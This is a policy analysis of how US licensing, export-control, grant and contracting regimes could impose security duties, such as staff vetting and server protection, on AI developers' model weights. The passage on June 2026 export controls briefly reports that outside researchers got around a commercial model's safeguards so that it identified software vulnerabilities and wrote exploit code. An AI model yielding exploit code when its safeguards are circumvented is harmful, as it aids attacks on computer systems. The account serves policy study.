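*Facility Security Clearance and Safeguarding of National Security Information and Restricted Data* (eCFR, 10 CFR Part 95) requires a licensee that needs to use or store the NRC's classified information to promptly request a facility clearance. The licensee submits a security plan, a floor plan and details of its foreign ties. The NRC then checks for foreign control, reviews the company's security and vets its senior managers. Licensees can receive Secret and Confidential information but not Top Secret.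 They must also follow the operating manual, according to an NRC guide (2024).

The companion rule, 10 CFR Part 25, covers individual employees. According to eCFR's *Access Authorization*, anyone who needs classified information must have an "L" or a "Q" authorization. The Q authorization requires a deeper investigation, covers Secret nuclear data and needs renewal every five years instead of the L's ten. The applicant normally pays what DCSA charges for the investigation, plus 90.2 percent of that amount for the NRC's processing.

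Under Part 95, licensees must report a suspected violation of the secrecy laws, such as the theft of a classified document, within one hour. They must log lesser incidents and send the NRC a copy of the log every month. The NRC can inspect their premises and records as it considers necessary.

The penalties are harsher than those for breaking DD Form 441, because Congress wrote them into the Atomic Energy Act. The NRC can ask a court for an injunction and, for some violations, a civil penalty. Most of the rules in Part 95 carry criminal penalties for willful violations. Losing or giving up a clearance does not release anyone from the rules.

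Even so, most nuclear licensees are outside the program. NRC's *Draft Supporting Statement for Nuclear Regulatory Commission Insider Threat Program for Licensees* counts 19 licensees with facility clearances and about 900 people with NRC clearances, 800 of whom work for three licensees. Clearances are mandatory for fuel companies whose technology is Restricted Data. The NRC invited other licensees to apply because it thought sharing some classified information with them would help national security. Those that accept must follow all the rules but can give up their access at any time without affecting their license.

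The reactor operators seem to be in the voluntary group. The NRC's *Draft OMB Supporting Statement*, which covers Part 95, counts 16 reactor licensees and four licensees that handle nuclear materials. Only four of the 20 keep classified information on their own premises. Several companies had recently left the voluntary program, though the NRC expected changes in the nuclear industry to bring in more companies that need access.

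### A reactor for the data center

Suppose Cedar buys a conventional reactor to power its data center and becomes an NRC licensee. It would probably not need classified information to run the reactor. If the NRC invited it to apply for access, perhaps to share classified warnings about threats to the plant, Cedar could decline and keep its license. If Cedar accepted, Part 95 would protect the warnings but not the model weights in the data center.

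A reactor license imposes some security duties unrelated to classified information. The regulation reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants* requires operators to run an access authorization program for people who work at the plant, as part of a security plan that the NRC approves. Under such a license, Cedar would have to vet its reactor technicians but not the engineers who can copy its model weights.

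The Atomic Energy Act also restricts foreign ownership of reactor licensees, although Congress relaxed this in 2024 for investors from certain friendly countries. The restriction could affect who can buy Cedar. But Cedar could put the reactor in a separate company, or buy electricity from a utility that already has a license. Microsoft did the latter in 2024, agreeing to buy power from a reactor that Constellation planned to restart at Three Mile Island. A company that can get the same electricity without a license has little reason to accept one with burdensome terms.

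### Eighteen days of export controls

Export licenses give the government more leverage. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of technology with both civilian and military uses, and in June 2026 it applied those controls to AI models for the first time.

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners, who used it to defend computer systems. Amazon researchers then got around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report.

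At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world. The company faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. The law firm HSF Kramer wrote that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The requirement would last until BIS revised or withdrew it, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*.

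Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that particular exports need a license. BIS can send one without first publishing a rule. The department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to the law and policy site Just Security.

The restriction covered foreigners inside the United States, including those Anthropic employed. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone, Americans included. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that the vulnerabilities were minor and that other public models could find them too. The company supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in a statute.

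More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), a congressional letter of June 18, called the action a significant new use of export powers that raised questions for other AI developers.

On June 26 Lutnick dropped the license requirement for a list of organizations that wanted to use Mythos 5. Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to the letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30, citing a BIS evaluation of the risk of the models falling into the wrong hands. Anthropic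 restored public access to Fable 5 the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company also promised to give officials early access to important new models, tell them promptly about serious ways around its safeguards, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help develop a voluntary security standard for the industry.

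The promise to report problems resembles the incident reporting that the NISP requires. But none of the published commitments would let officials inspect the servers that hold Anthropic's weights, vet the people who can copy them or limit foreign ownership. The commitments reflect the government's main worry, which was what customers could do with the models.

### Does export law cover a model?

Lutnick cited two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An existing regulation lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

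The law firm Mayer Brown questioned how well either power fitted the case. It wrote in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that this seems to be the first time BIS has treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, and Lutnick did not identify that item.

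It was also unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely is not an export if the customer does not receive the underlying technology or source code. A customer in Toronto who asks Fable 5 a question does not receive its weights. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it.

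Mayer Brown accepted that concern about foreign military intelligence had a factual basis, but found no precedent for using it to restrict every foreign person in every country. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. The controls were withdrawn a few days later, which probably left the court with little to decide.

Another possible objection is procedural. The section of the 2018 act that Lutnick cited covers technologies the government has identified through an interagency process, which must include a public comment period. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). A company would have limited options for contesting this, because Congress exempted most export control decisions from the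 usual kind of judicial review.

The government would have a better case if it controlled only the weights. Sending a copy of the weights to a server abroad looks much more like an ordinary technology export than answering a customer's question does. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 also set a precedent by controlling some model weights, although the Trump administration chose not to enforce it. So the legal objections to the June letter are weaker against controls on weights, which would matter most for protecting a model from theft.

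### What an export license could require

If Commerce controlled Cedar's weights, the rules would also apply inside Cedar's offices. Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's country. Permanent residents do not count as foreign persons. Cedar might therefore need a license before an Indian engineer on a work visa could handle its weights, but not if the engineer had a green card.

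Companies in other industries manage this with a technology control plan, which sets out written procedures for deciding who may use controlled technology and under what conditions. BIS looks for management commitment, physical and information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. BIS can also make a license conditional on such safeguards, which makes the company's plan legally binding.

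| | NISP operating manual | Technology control plan |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Classified information | Technology that needs an export license, which could include weights |
| Vetting | Government investigation of anyone who needs classified information, normally US citizens only | The company's own screening, mainly of foreign employees |
| Foreign ownership | Disclosure, and safeguards where needed | No general limit on who owns a US company |
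| Inspection | Regular DCSA reviews and an annual self-inspection | Self-evaluation, though BIS can demand records |
| Incident reports | Mandatory | Mostly voluntary, unless the license requires them |
| Penalties | Loss of the clearance and of classified work | Loss of the license, fines and, for willful violations, up to 20 years in prison |

A facility clearance can miss the engineers who run a training cluster, but a technology control plan could cover them. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* proposes that labs match vetting to each employee's access. Most employees would get basic checks. Those who test unreleased models for hacking or weapons abilities would face a closer look at their foreign contacts, and the few who can move raw weights or disable safeguards would get the strictest review. Labs would also log what employees ask internal models, because a model can produce controlled information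 that nobody has stored in a file.

But the deemed-export rule concerns foreigners, so a US citizen secretly working for a foreign government could handle Cedar's weights without a license, and would break the export rules only by passing them on. Cedar could vet its American staff too, though California law might make this harder. Employers there who use an outside investigator must tell the candidate about the inquiry and offer a copy of the report. A witness told a Senate committee that these requirements can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence.

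Cedar would badly need the license. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated in 2023 that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad. Each deemed-export application covers one person, who can't do the controlled work while BIS considers the application. If BIS also controlled remote access, as it did in June, Cedar could lose its foreign customers. Cedar would probably accept a demanding security plan in return for one license that covered its whole business.

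BIS has used security terms in this way before. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let approved companies build overseas data centers with fewer licenses if they met security standards. For Cedar, BIS could plausibly justify requiring guarded servers and staff vetting as ways to stop the weights from going abroad illegally. A limit on foreign shareholders who never receive controlled technology would be harder to justify.

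### Controls since June

No rule published since June appears to control AI models themselves. In November, BIS (2026) announced a rule on remote access to advanced chips and servers. It took effect on November 19 and requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that provide significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). By controlling the chips, BIS can restrict a remote service without having to argue that the service itself is an export.

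The control on weights is probably no longer in force. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, reported that BIS had formally repealed the rule that contained it. The department could still send another developer a letter like the one it sent Anthropic. As a more predictable approach, Mayer Brown suggested that BIS publish the technical features that concerned it and put models with those features in a temporary control category. Developers would then know before a launch whether they needed a license.

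### Telecom carriers and imaging satellites

Two other licensing systems impose security duties on companies that may hold no classified information. One covers telecom carriers with foreign owners. A carrier needs authorization from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to offer international service from the United States, and the Communications Act lets the FCC attach conditions that serve the public interest.

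When a carrier with significant foreign ownership applies for a license, the FCC generally consults Team Telecom, a committee that the attorney general leads with the secretaries of defense and homeland security. The committee can recommend that the FCC make approval conditional on a security agreement. The agreement may require the carrier to store American customers' records in the United States, vet staff with access to its network, seek approval for equipment suppliers, report breaches and admit inspectors. Under a 2003 agreement with Global Crossing, an undersea cable company that a Singaporean firm was buying, officials could visit its American network center with 30 minutes' notice.

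These duties come close to those of the NISP, and the FCC can enforce them by taking away the carrier's right to operate. In October 2021 it revoked the authorization of China Telecom's American subsidiary, in part because the company had broken security promises it made in 2007. A federal appeals court upheld the decision the following year.

Cedar would need the FCC's permission to offer international phone service, but it doesn't need it to offer a chatbot. The telecom agreements also address foreign ownership, so a carrier with only American owners would not normally have to sign one. A similar system for AI might not cover a developer with poor security if its investors were American.

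Satellite imaging is a closer comparison because American-owned companies need a license too. A 1992 law requires a private company to have a license to operate an imaging satellite from the United States and to run the satellite in a way that preserves national security. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) issues the licenses and can inspect licensees and fine them for violations.

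NOAA's 2020 rules set a satellite's license conditions according to whether other companies can produce similar images. A satellite faces the fewest conditions if its images are no better than those available from foreign companies outside NOAA's control. If only American companies can match its images, the government can temporarily limit what the operator photographs or sells. A satellite that no other company can match can face extra conditions, which normally expire within three years. NOAA removed 39 such conditions from existing licenses in 2023. Operators of more capable satellites must also encrypt their communications and protect their systems against unauthorized access.

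Congress could adapt this approach to AI, with stricter rules for models that no foreign developer can match. If Chinese developers are as close behind as some estimates suggest, the strictest rules might not apply to any one model for long. The satellite rules would also need additions to protect model weights properly, because they deal mainly with what a satellite can reveal and who controls it, and do not require the government to vet everyone who works with the technology. Most importantly, an act of Congress requires satellite operators to have a license, and no equivalent act exists for AI.

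### Is there already a license in practice?

Some critics think the Trump administration has created a licensing system for AI without such an act. A section of the June 2 executive order set up a voluntary government review of advanced models before their release. It stated that nothing in the section authorized a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Ten days later, Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a license.

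The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the review is now voluntary in name only. Its best evidence is OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.6 on June 26. OpenAI had planned to give the public access immediately but limited the model to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news." The administration approved a wider launch in July and reportedly finished its review framework in August without publishing it.

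HSF Kramer also saw the threat of sudden export controls as a serious risk for companies that refuse to take part. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, warned in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that without a shared standard, each lab may have to negotiate with officials alone and could find it hard to resist government pressure.

The administration's defenders can point out that the order and the June letter are legally consistent. The disclaimer limits only what its own section of the order authorizes and leaves the Commerce Department's export powers unchanged. The controls also lasted less than three weeks and covered two models. Companies sometimes release powerful models slowly for their own reasons, as Anthropic did when it limited Mythos 5 to trusted partners before Lutnick's letter. The Center for American Progress itself accepts that the government may sometimes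 need to act against a dangerous model.

"De facto licensing" still fairly describes what happened in June and early July, when two leading developers waited for officials to approve wider access to their models. It is harder to tell whether the system has continued, because the public cannot read the framework or see what officials ask for.

Officials could use the same pressure to demand vetted engineers or inspections of the servers that hold a model's weights. A company worried about its next launch might agree. But an informal promise would be much weaker than a condition in an FCC or NOAA license. The company could break the promise when the pressure eased, and officials would need to find a law that let them punish it. If they threatened export controls to enforce the promise, they would face the same doubts about their authority that Legion raised in June.

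## Could a grant, a research agreement or an unclassified contract carry such duties?

Any of these agreements can carry NISP-style duties if the agency has authority to ask for them and the developer accepts. In practice, most require protection only for what the government supplies or pays for. A developer gives up little by refusing a grant or a lease of federal land, and more by refusing a defense contract. A proposed rule on foreign control of defense suppliers and an AI security framework that Congress ordered in December 2025 would go further, but neither is in effect yet. The framework explicitly covers model weights.

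### Grants

A grant pays for work that serves a public purpose, while a procurement contract buys something for the government's own use. Grants are rarely classified, partly because an agency that wants secret technology for itself will normally use a contract. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of computer science, tells grantees that its awards fund unclassified research they can publish and will not give them access to classified information.

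An agency can still make a classified grant. The Federal Register text of the Information Security Oversight Office's directive covers grantees on the same terms as contractors once an agency releases classified information to them. It also allows a clearance limited to a particular agreement or agency. A developer with such a grant would be in much the same position as Alder.

Leading AI companies raise so much private money that few of them need grants. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, does have federal research funding. In 2025 the NSF committed $75 million to a project the institute leads, and the chipmaker NVIDIA added $77 million. The project is building open models for scientists, and the institute publishes its weights for anyone to download, so guarding them against theft would be pointless.

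Suppose Cedar, which has no federal ties, accepts a grant to build a model that predicts how new materials behave. The government's general grant rules, revised in 2024, require recipients to take reasonable cybersecurity measures to protect sensitive information, including information the recipient considers sensitive. Agencies can choose whether to apply these rules to companies. Even if the agency applied them to Cedar, the "reasonable" standard would leave most decisions about security measures to the company.

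Universities face requirements closer to those in the operating manual. A 2021 presidential memorandum called for research security programs at institutions that receive more than $50 million a year in federal science funding. The programs cover cybersecurity, foreign travel and staff training. But the White House guidelines that followed in 2024 applied to universities, nonprofit research institutes and federally funded research centers, so they didn't cover a company like Cedar.

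A directive that President Reagan signed in 1985 discourages agencies from adding their own controls to federally funded fundamental research. Agencies that need to control the results should classify them. Otherwise, they should not restrict the research unless a statute provides for it. The directive defines fundamental research as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish, so it would not help Cedar resist security terms for a model it planned to keep private.

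### How far a grant condition can reach

The agency could clearly require Cedar to guard the materials model. It would have a weaker case for requiring Cedar to guard its chatbot as well, which the grant did not pay for.

In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Supreme Court held 6–2 that a condition on federal funding to fight HIV and AIDS abroad violated the First Amendment. Congress had required groups receiving the money to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Some groups objected that this could alienate host governments and make it harder to work with prostitutes. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, distinguished between conditions that define what the government is paying for and conditions that use the money to control speech outside the program.

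Under that ruling, the agency would have trouble using the grant to stop Cedar from publishing research it had paid for itself. A requirement to vet the chatbot's engineers also applies outside the funded project, but it does not make Cedar express or suppress an opinion. The government could cite *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), in which the Court let Congress withhold funds from universities that restricted military recruiters. The Court reasoned that Congress could have directly required the universities to admit the recruiters, so it could also make access a condition of funding. The same reasoning could support a security condition that Congress wrote.

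An agency acting alone would have more difficulty because it needs statutory authority for the conditions it adds. During President Trump's first term, several appeals courts rejected immigration conditions on police grants because Congress had not authorized them, although the Second Circuit upheld them. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), a case about highway money, the Supreme Court said that conditions on grants to states must be clear and may be invalid if they are unrelated to the purpose of the spending.

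A grant can restrict what a company does elsewhere if the statute is clear and the grant is large enough. The CHIPS Act of 2022 offered billions of dollars for American chip factories. Recipients had to agree not to expand most advanced chip production in China for ten years, and the Commerce Department can recover the full grant from any that break the agreement. Congress could similarly offer AI developers money on the condition that they secure all their weights.

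Bullock and colleagues thought it reasonably likely that the government would use funding conditions to help oversee advanced AI, but they qualified their mention of grants with "perhaps". The main difficulty is probably that leading AI developers have other sources of money. A few billion dollars may change a chipmaker's plans for where to put a factory, but a leading AI developer can raise that much from investors who do not require inspections of its servers.

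### Working with the national laboratories

A company can also work with the government under a cooperative research and development agreement. The federal laboratory contributes staff, equipment or expertise, but the law does not allow it to pay the company. The company contributes its own resources and sometimes pays the laboratory.

AI developers have obvious reasons to want such partnerships, since the national laboratories have scientific data and specialists that are hard to find elsewhere. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would put one of its models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for scientists at three nuclear weapons laboratories. Companies seldom publish the terms of these arrangements, or even say what legal form they take, so it is hard to know what security duties they have accepted. (Agreements to let the government test models for dangerous abilities are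 a separate matter.)

Most cooperative research is unclassified. If a project requires the company's staff to see classified information, the Energy Department or another responsible agency must clear them, and the NISP applies in the usual way. In unclassified projects, the company's employees must follow the laboratory's rules when they visit or use its computers, and foreign employees may need special approval.

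Some of the legal protection covers the company. The laboratory must not disclose trade secrets it receives from the company, and it can keep certain joint results confidential for up to five years. A developer that lent its weights to a laboratory would therefore have good reason to ask the government for security promises, just as the government would have good reason to ask the developer for them.

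The government has used research agreements to influence what companies do outside the laboratory. In 1997 a group led by Intel agreed to pay national laboratories about $250 million to develop a new way of printing computer chips with extreme ultraviolet light. The Energy Department let ASML, a Dutch company, join after it promised to do research and some manufacturing in the United States. ASML accepted these terms because the laboratories had expertise it could not easily get elsewhere. An AI developer might likewise accept staff vetting or limits on foreign investors, but only if a laboratory could offer something comparably valuable.

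The Genesis Mission may come closest to that. Trump created it by executive order in November 2025 to speed up scientific research by combining AI with the Energy Department's data and supercomputers. The order directed the department to set cybersecurity standards for outside partners that use its data, models and computers, and to vet people who want access. The next month, the department announced agreements with 24 organizations, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI described its agreement as a memorandum of understanding, which usually records what the two sides hope to do and leaves binding terms for later.

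Some of this work may become classified. In section 4(d) of the June 2026 national security memo, the White House directed the energy secretary to use the Genesis Mission to develop AI for national security missions, including through partnerships with private companies.

Suppose Cedar joins the Genesis Mission to train a model on unpublished fusion data. The department could vet the engineers who handle the data, set rules for the computers that store it and restrict what Cedar does with the resulting model. The engineers who run Cedar's commercial servers would not need access to any of this, so the department would have no ordinary reason to vet them. It could still ask to vet them, since the partnership is voluntary for both sides. If Cedar refused, it would lose access to the fusion data and government supercomputers but could still sell its chatbot.

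### Other-transaction agreements

The Defense Department made some of its first large deals with AI developers through other-transaction agreements, which are legally neither procurement contracts nor grants. Congress first allowed NASA to use them in 1958 and later gave the Defense Department similar powers, partly to attract companies that avoid normal government contracting. OpenAI received one in June 2025 to develop prototype AI tools for the department, and Anthropic received one the following month. Each was worth up to $200 million.

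The Federal Acquisition Regulation generally does not apply to these agreements, so officials cannot rely on its standard security clause to make the operating manual binding. If the work is classified, the negotiators have to write equivalent terms into the agreement, and the company still needs a clearance.

For unclassified work, the government and the developer have a lot of freedom in setting terms. They could agree that the developer will keep its model weights in a guarded data center, vet everyone who can copy them, report attempted thefts within a day and give notice of new foreign investors. These terms would not require a new regulation, provided that they served the purpose for which Congress allowed the agreement.

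The developer is just as free to refuse, but it would lose the payment and perhaps much more, because a successful prototype can lead to a production contract without another competition. A start-up that hopes to sell mainly to the military therefore has a strong reason to accept. OpenAI could more easily afford to give up $200 million, although it might still want the influence and later business that come with being a military supplier.

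Officials also have to decide how to use their bargaining power. The June memo tells agencies to make sure that suppliers cannot cut off military AI systems, but it leaves the security of the companies' own technology to voluntary partnerships. Section 5(e) gave officials 120 days, until early October, to develop baseline AI security practices for national security agencies. Negotiators could then copy those practices into their agreements, although the memo does not require them to do so for a developer's commercial systems.

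### Federal land for data centers

President Biden tried to protect commercial model weights through leases of federal sites. In *Statement by President Biden on the Executive Order on Advancing U.S. Leadership* (Biden, 2025), he announced that the Defense and Energy departments would lease the sites to companies building infrastructure for advanced AI. The underlying order, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (White House, 2025), dates from January 14, six days before he left office.

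Under the order, leaseholders were to follow standards for physical, cyber and supply chain security, and the property they had to protect included model weights developed, used or stored at the site. They were also to work with the government's AI Safety Institute to evaluate the national security risks of models there. These duties did not depend on whether the weights were classified or whether the government had helped pay for them.

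This approach was more direct than the NISP's. If Cedar had trained its chatbot in a data center on federal land, the lease could have required protection for the chatbot's weights themselves. But the lease probably would not have covered a copy on Cedar's servers elsewhere, and a thief could have stolen the weights from that copy instead.

The policy lasted six months. In July 2025 Trump revoked it in section 4 of *EO 14318*, which focuses on building data centers faster. The new order speeds up environmental reviews and directs the Commerce Department to offer large projects financial support, such as loans, grants and tax incentives. Agencies must identify existing sources of support "consistent with the protection of national security", but the order has no equivalent of Biden's standards for model weights.

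The government still wants to lease federal land for AI data centers. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four sites for data centers and power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. The Air Force offered land at five bases that October. The main statute on leasing military land lets officials set terms they think will promote national defense or serve the public interest, so they could probably bring back a clause on model weights without new legislation.

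Such a clause might still not bind the AI developer. The tenant could be a data center company that builds the site and rents computing power to several AI companies. The lease would bind the tenant, which would then have to write matching terms into its customer contracts. Any of these companies could avoid the clause by using private land. Federal sites are attractive if they offer faster access to electricity, but a developer that already has enough power would lose little by turning one down.

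### Unclassified defense contracts

An ordinary defense contract gives the government more leverage, and most defense suppliers already have some cybersecurity duties. The Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS) adds the Defense Department's own rules to the general purchasing regulations. One DFARS clause requires contractors to protect certain sensitive but unclassified defense information and to report within 72 hours any cyber incident that affects it. The protections come from NIST SP 800-171, a federal cybersecurity standard.

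From November 2026, the second phase of the department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification program would have required many suppliers to pass an outside assessment of their compliance. But the department's chief information officer suspended that phase in July, according to a Department of War (2026) memo to contracting officials. Officials can still ask suppliers to assess themselves, and the underlying security standard remains in force.

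These rules apply to the department's information, much as the operating manual applies to classified information. If Birch received sensitive drawings for its spare-parts tool, it would have to protect the drawings and the systems that held them. The rules would not normally cover Birch's commercial weights. The clause also does not apply to contracts solely for off-the-shelf products.

**Section 847** of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2020 deals with who controls the supplier. Foreign ownership reviews have generally applied only to companies that hold or want a facility clearance. Section 847 tells the department to extend them to unclassified contracts worth more than $5 million. The rule to implement it, which the department proposed in the Federal Register (2026) on May 7, would work like this:

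1. Before bidding, the company sends DCSA the SF 328, the same form on foreign ties that applicants for a clearance complete. It also provides contact details for any foreign owners who count as beneficial owners, meaning the people or organizations that ultimately benefit from or control a holding.
2. DCSA reviews the information and advises the office that needs the work. That office decides whether the company's ownership poses a risk and whether safeguards could reduce it.
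3. If safeguards are necessary, the company must agree to them when it receives the contract and put them in place within 90 days.
4. A contracting officer may not award, modify or extend the contract unless DCSA's online system lists the company as eligible.
5. During the contract, the company updates its form when its ownership changes. If a change may put it under foreign control or influence, it has three business days to report the details. If DCSA warns of a risk, the company has ten business days to start acting on the agency's recommendations.
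6. The same terms apply to subcontracts above $5 million, and the main contractor must check that each of those subcontractors is eligible.

The rule would use a broader test of foreign influence for companies without clearances. The test would be met if a foreign interest could influence management in a way that might endanger national security, compromise "sensitive data, systems, or processes", or harm the company's work on the contract. The text does not mention model weights, but an official could reasonably treat a model that the military relies on as a sensitive system.

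If Birch's subcontract grew to $6 million and involved custom work, the aircraft maker could not sign it until Birch had declared its foreign ties to DCSA, including the pension fund's stake if it was large enough to be reportable on the form. A small, passive investment might require no safeguards, or only a board resolution. Birch would lose the subcontract if it refused to file the form. Even if it filed, the government would not vet its engineers and DCSA would not inspect its data center, because the rule covers little besides foreign influence.

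### The exception for commercial products

Section 847 would not impose even these limited duties on most AI developers. It does not cover commercial products and services unless a senior defense official decides that a particular contract involves a national security risk because of sensitive data, systems or processes. A chatbot subscription that anyone can buy is a commercial service. Google, for example, supplies a version of its Gemini models for unclassified use across the military, and a contract for such a service would be exempt by default, whatever its value.

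The department has not been consistent about the exception. In its legal reasoning, it argues for keeping the power to cover commercial purchases because the risk relates to a company's ownership and "not necessarily what is being procured", which is as true of an AI subscription as of a missile part. But in its cost estimates, it assumes that no purely commercial award will have to comply, because it cannot predict how many an official would choose to cover. When it published the proposal, it had not decided who that official would be.

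The Council of Defense and Space Industry Associations (CODSIA, 2026) asked the department to name the official and explain how the decision would work. AI developers have a particular reason to want an answer because the use of a general model can change quickly. A service first used to draft emails could be used to analyze sensitive logistics data a few months later, and an official could then decide that the next contract needed a foreign ownership review.

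Section 847 does not cover civilian agencies. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to offer their services to federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year, and Google charged less than 50 cents. The price of an AI service may therefore be a poor measure of how widely the government depends on it, which makes a dollar threshold an awkward way to identify the most important suppliers.

### Why the ownership rule is taking so long

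Congress passed section 847 in December 2019. In May 2024, the department issued DoD Instruction 5205.87, its internal procedures for collecting ownership information and dealing with risks, according to Mondaq's *DoD Proposes Expanding FOCI Requirements to Cover Unclassified Contracts* (2026). An internal instruction binds defense officials but not suppliers, so the department still needed a contract clause, which it proposed two years later.

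The comment period closed on July 6, 2026. In *Proposed Rule Issued to Implement Expanded FOCI Disclosure and Risk Mitigation Requirements* (2026), Covington expected a final rule before the end of the year, but the department does not appear to have published one by early December. Birch has nothing to file under section 847 until it does.

The workload is one problem, since the department estimates that the rule could affect 37,740 companies, each of which might have to send DCSA its ownership details. The estimate is rough, because the department multiplied the 3,774 companies that win large noncommercial contracts in an average year by two for bidders and by five for subcontractors.

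DCSA has begun to prepare for its wider duty to vet companies. It added 76 industrial security staff in fiscal year 2025, and GAO reports that 42 went to headquarters, partly to support that duty. DCSA is also replacing the online system that would be used to decide whether a supplier is eligible. GAO warned that the replacement could have some of the old system's problems because DCSA had not consulted users throughout the project. CODSIA wants DCSA to expand its capacity and test the process before the rule applies broadly. That seems sensible, since a backlog could delay contracts for companies with no worrying foreign ties.

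The cost to companies is also uncertain. The department estimated that checking the forms before each bid would cost bidders a combined $168,534 a year, based on ten minutes per check. It relied on existing estimates for filling in the forms and left out the cost of any safeguards. For a developer with a large foreign investor, changing the board or the investor's rights could cost far more than the paperwork.

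### A security framework that covers model weights

Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 addresses the theft of model weights more directly. It requires the Defense Department to develop a security framework for the AI systems it acquires and then require its suppliers to follow it (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025, in AGORA, a database of AI laws). The framework must address theft, tampering and incident reporting, and it covers model weights and training methods as well as the finished system. For the most capable systems, the strictest requirements should provide protection similar to that of the government's national security systems. Because the section applies to any "contract or other agreement" for developing, deploying, storing or hosting such AI, it could also cover other-transaction agreements and commercial subscriptions.

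The act sets no deadline for the framework, though the department had to send Congress a progress report by June 16, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026). The department must also weigh the benefits of better security against the risk of slowing AI development. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites a January strategy memo in which Secretary Hegseth declared that "speed wins", which suggests the department may favor speed. Even a strict framework would apply only to developers that supply the department, so it would not cover Cedar.

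The agreements compare as follows for a developer that does no classified work:

| Agreement | Do AI developers have one in 2026? | Does it involve classified information? | What security terms can it carry? | What does refusing cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research grant | Rarely, among leading companies | Very rarely | Protection for the funded work; wider duties if Congress authorizes them | The grant, which a well-funded developer can replace |
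| Cooperative research agreement | Some work with national laboratories, but the terms are seldom public | Usually not | Rules for the laboratory's data, computers and visitors, plus other terms both sides accept | Access to the laboratory's staff and equipment |
| Genesis Mission partnership | Yes, several leading developers | Not necessarily, but national security projects may | Vetting and cybersecurity for people and systems that use the department's resources | Scientific data and supercomputer time |
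| Other-transaction agreement | Yes; OpenAI and Anthropic received them in 2025 | Depends on the project | Almost any lawful term related to the project, including security for weights | The payment and a possible production contract |
| Lease of federal land | More likely for data center companies | Not by itself | Security for the site and for weights stored there, though the 2025 requirement is gone | A building site and perhaps faster access to power |
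| Unclassified defense contract | Yes, often for commercial services | No | Cybersecurity for defense information now; foreign ownership reviews and security for weights once the pending rules exist | Defense sales |

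## Is there a way into the program without a classified contract?

A company can enter the program without a classified contract, but a federal agency or a cleared company has to sponsor it, and it has to need classified information for a legitimate government purpose. That purpose could be preparing a bid, for example, or receiving secret warnings about cyberattacks. There is no public sign that an AI developer has entered the NISP in either of these ways.

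### The sponsorship rule

Suppose Cedar, the hypothetical developer with no federal tie, decides that government vetting and inspections would help protect its model weights. It offers to sign the security agreement, DD Form 441, and to follow the whole operating manual. DCSA would have to refuse because, under ISOO's directive to the agencies in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Security classification requirements and guidance*, a company "cannot apply for its own eligibility determination".

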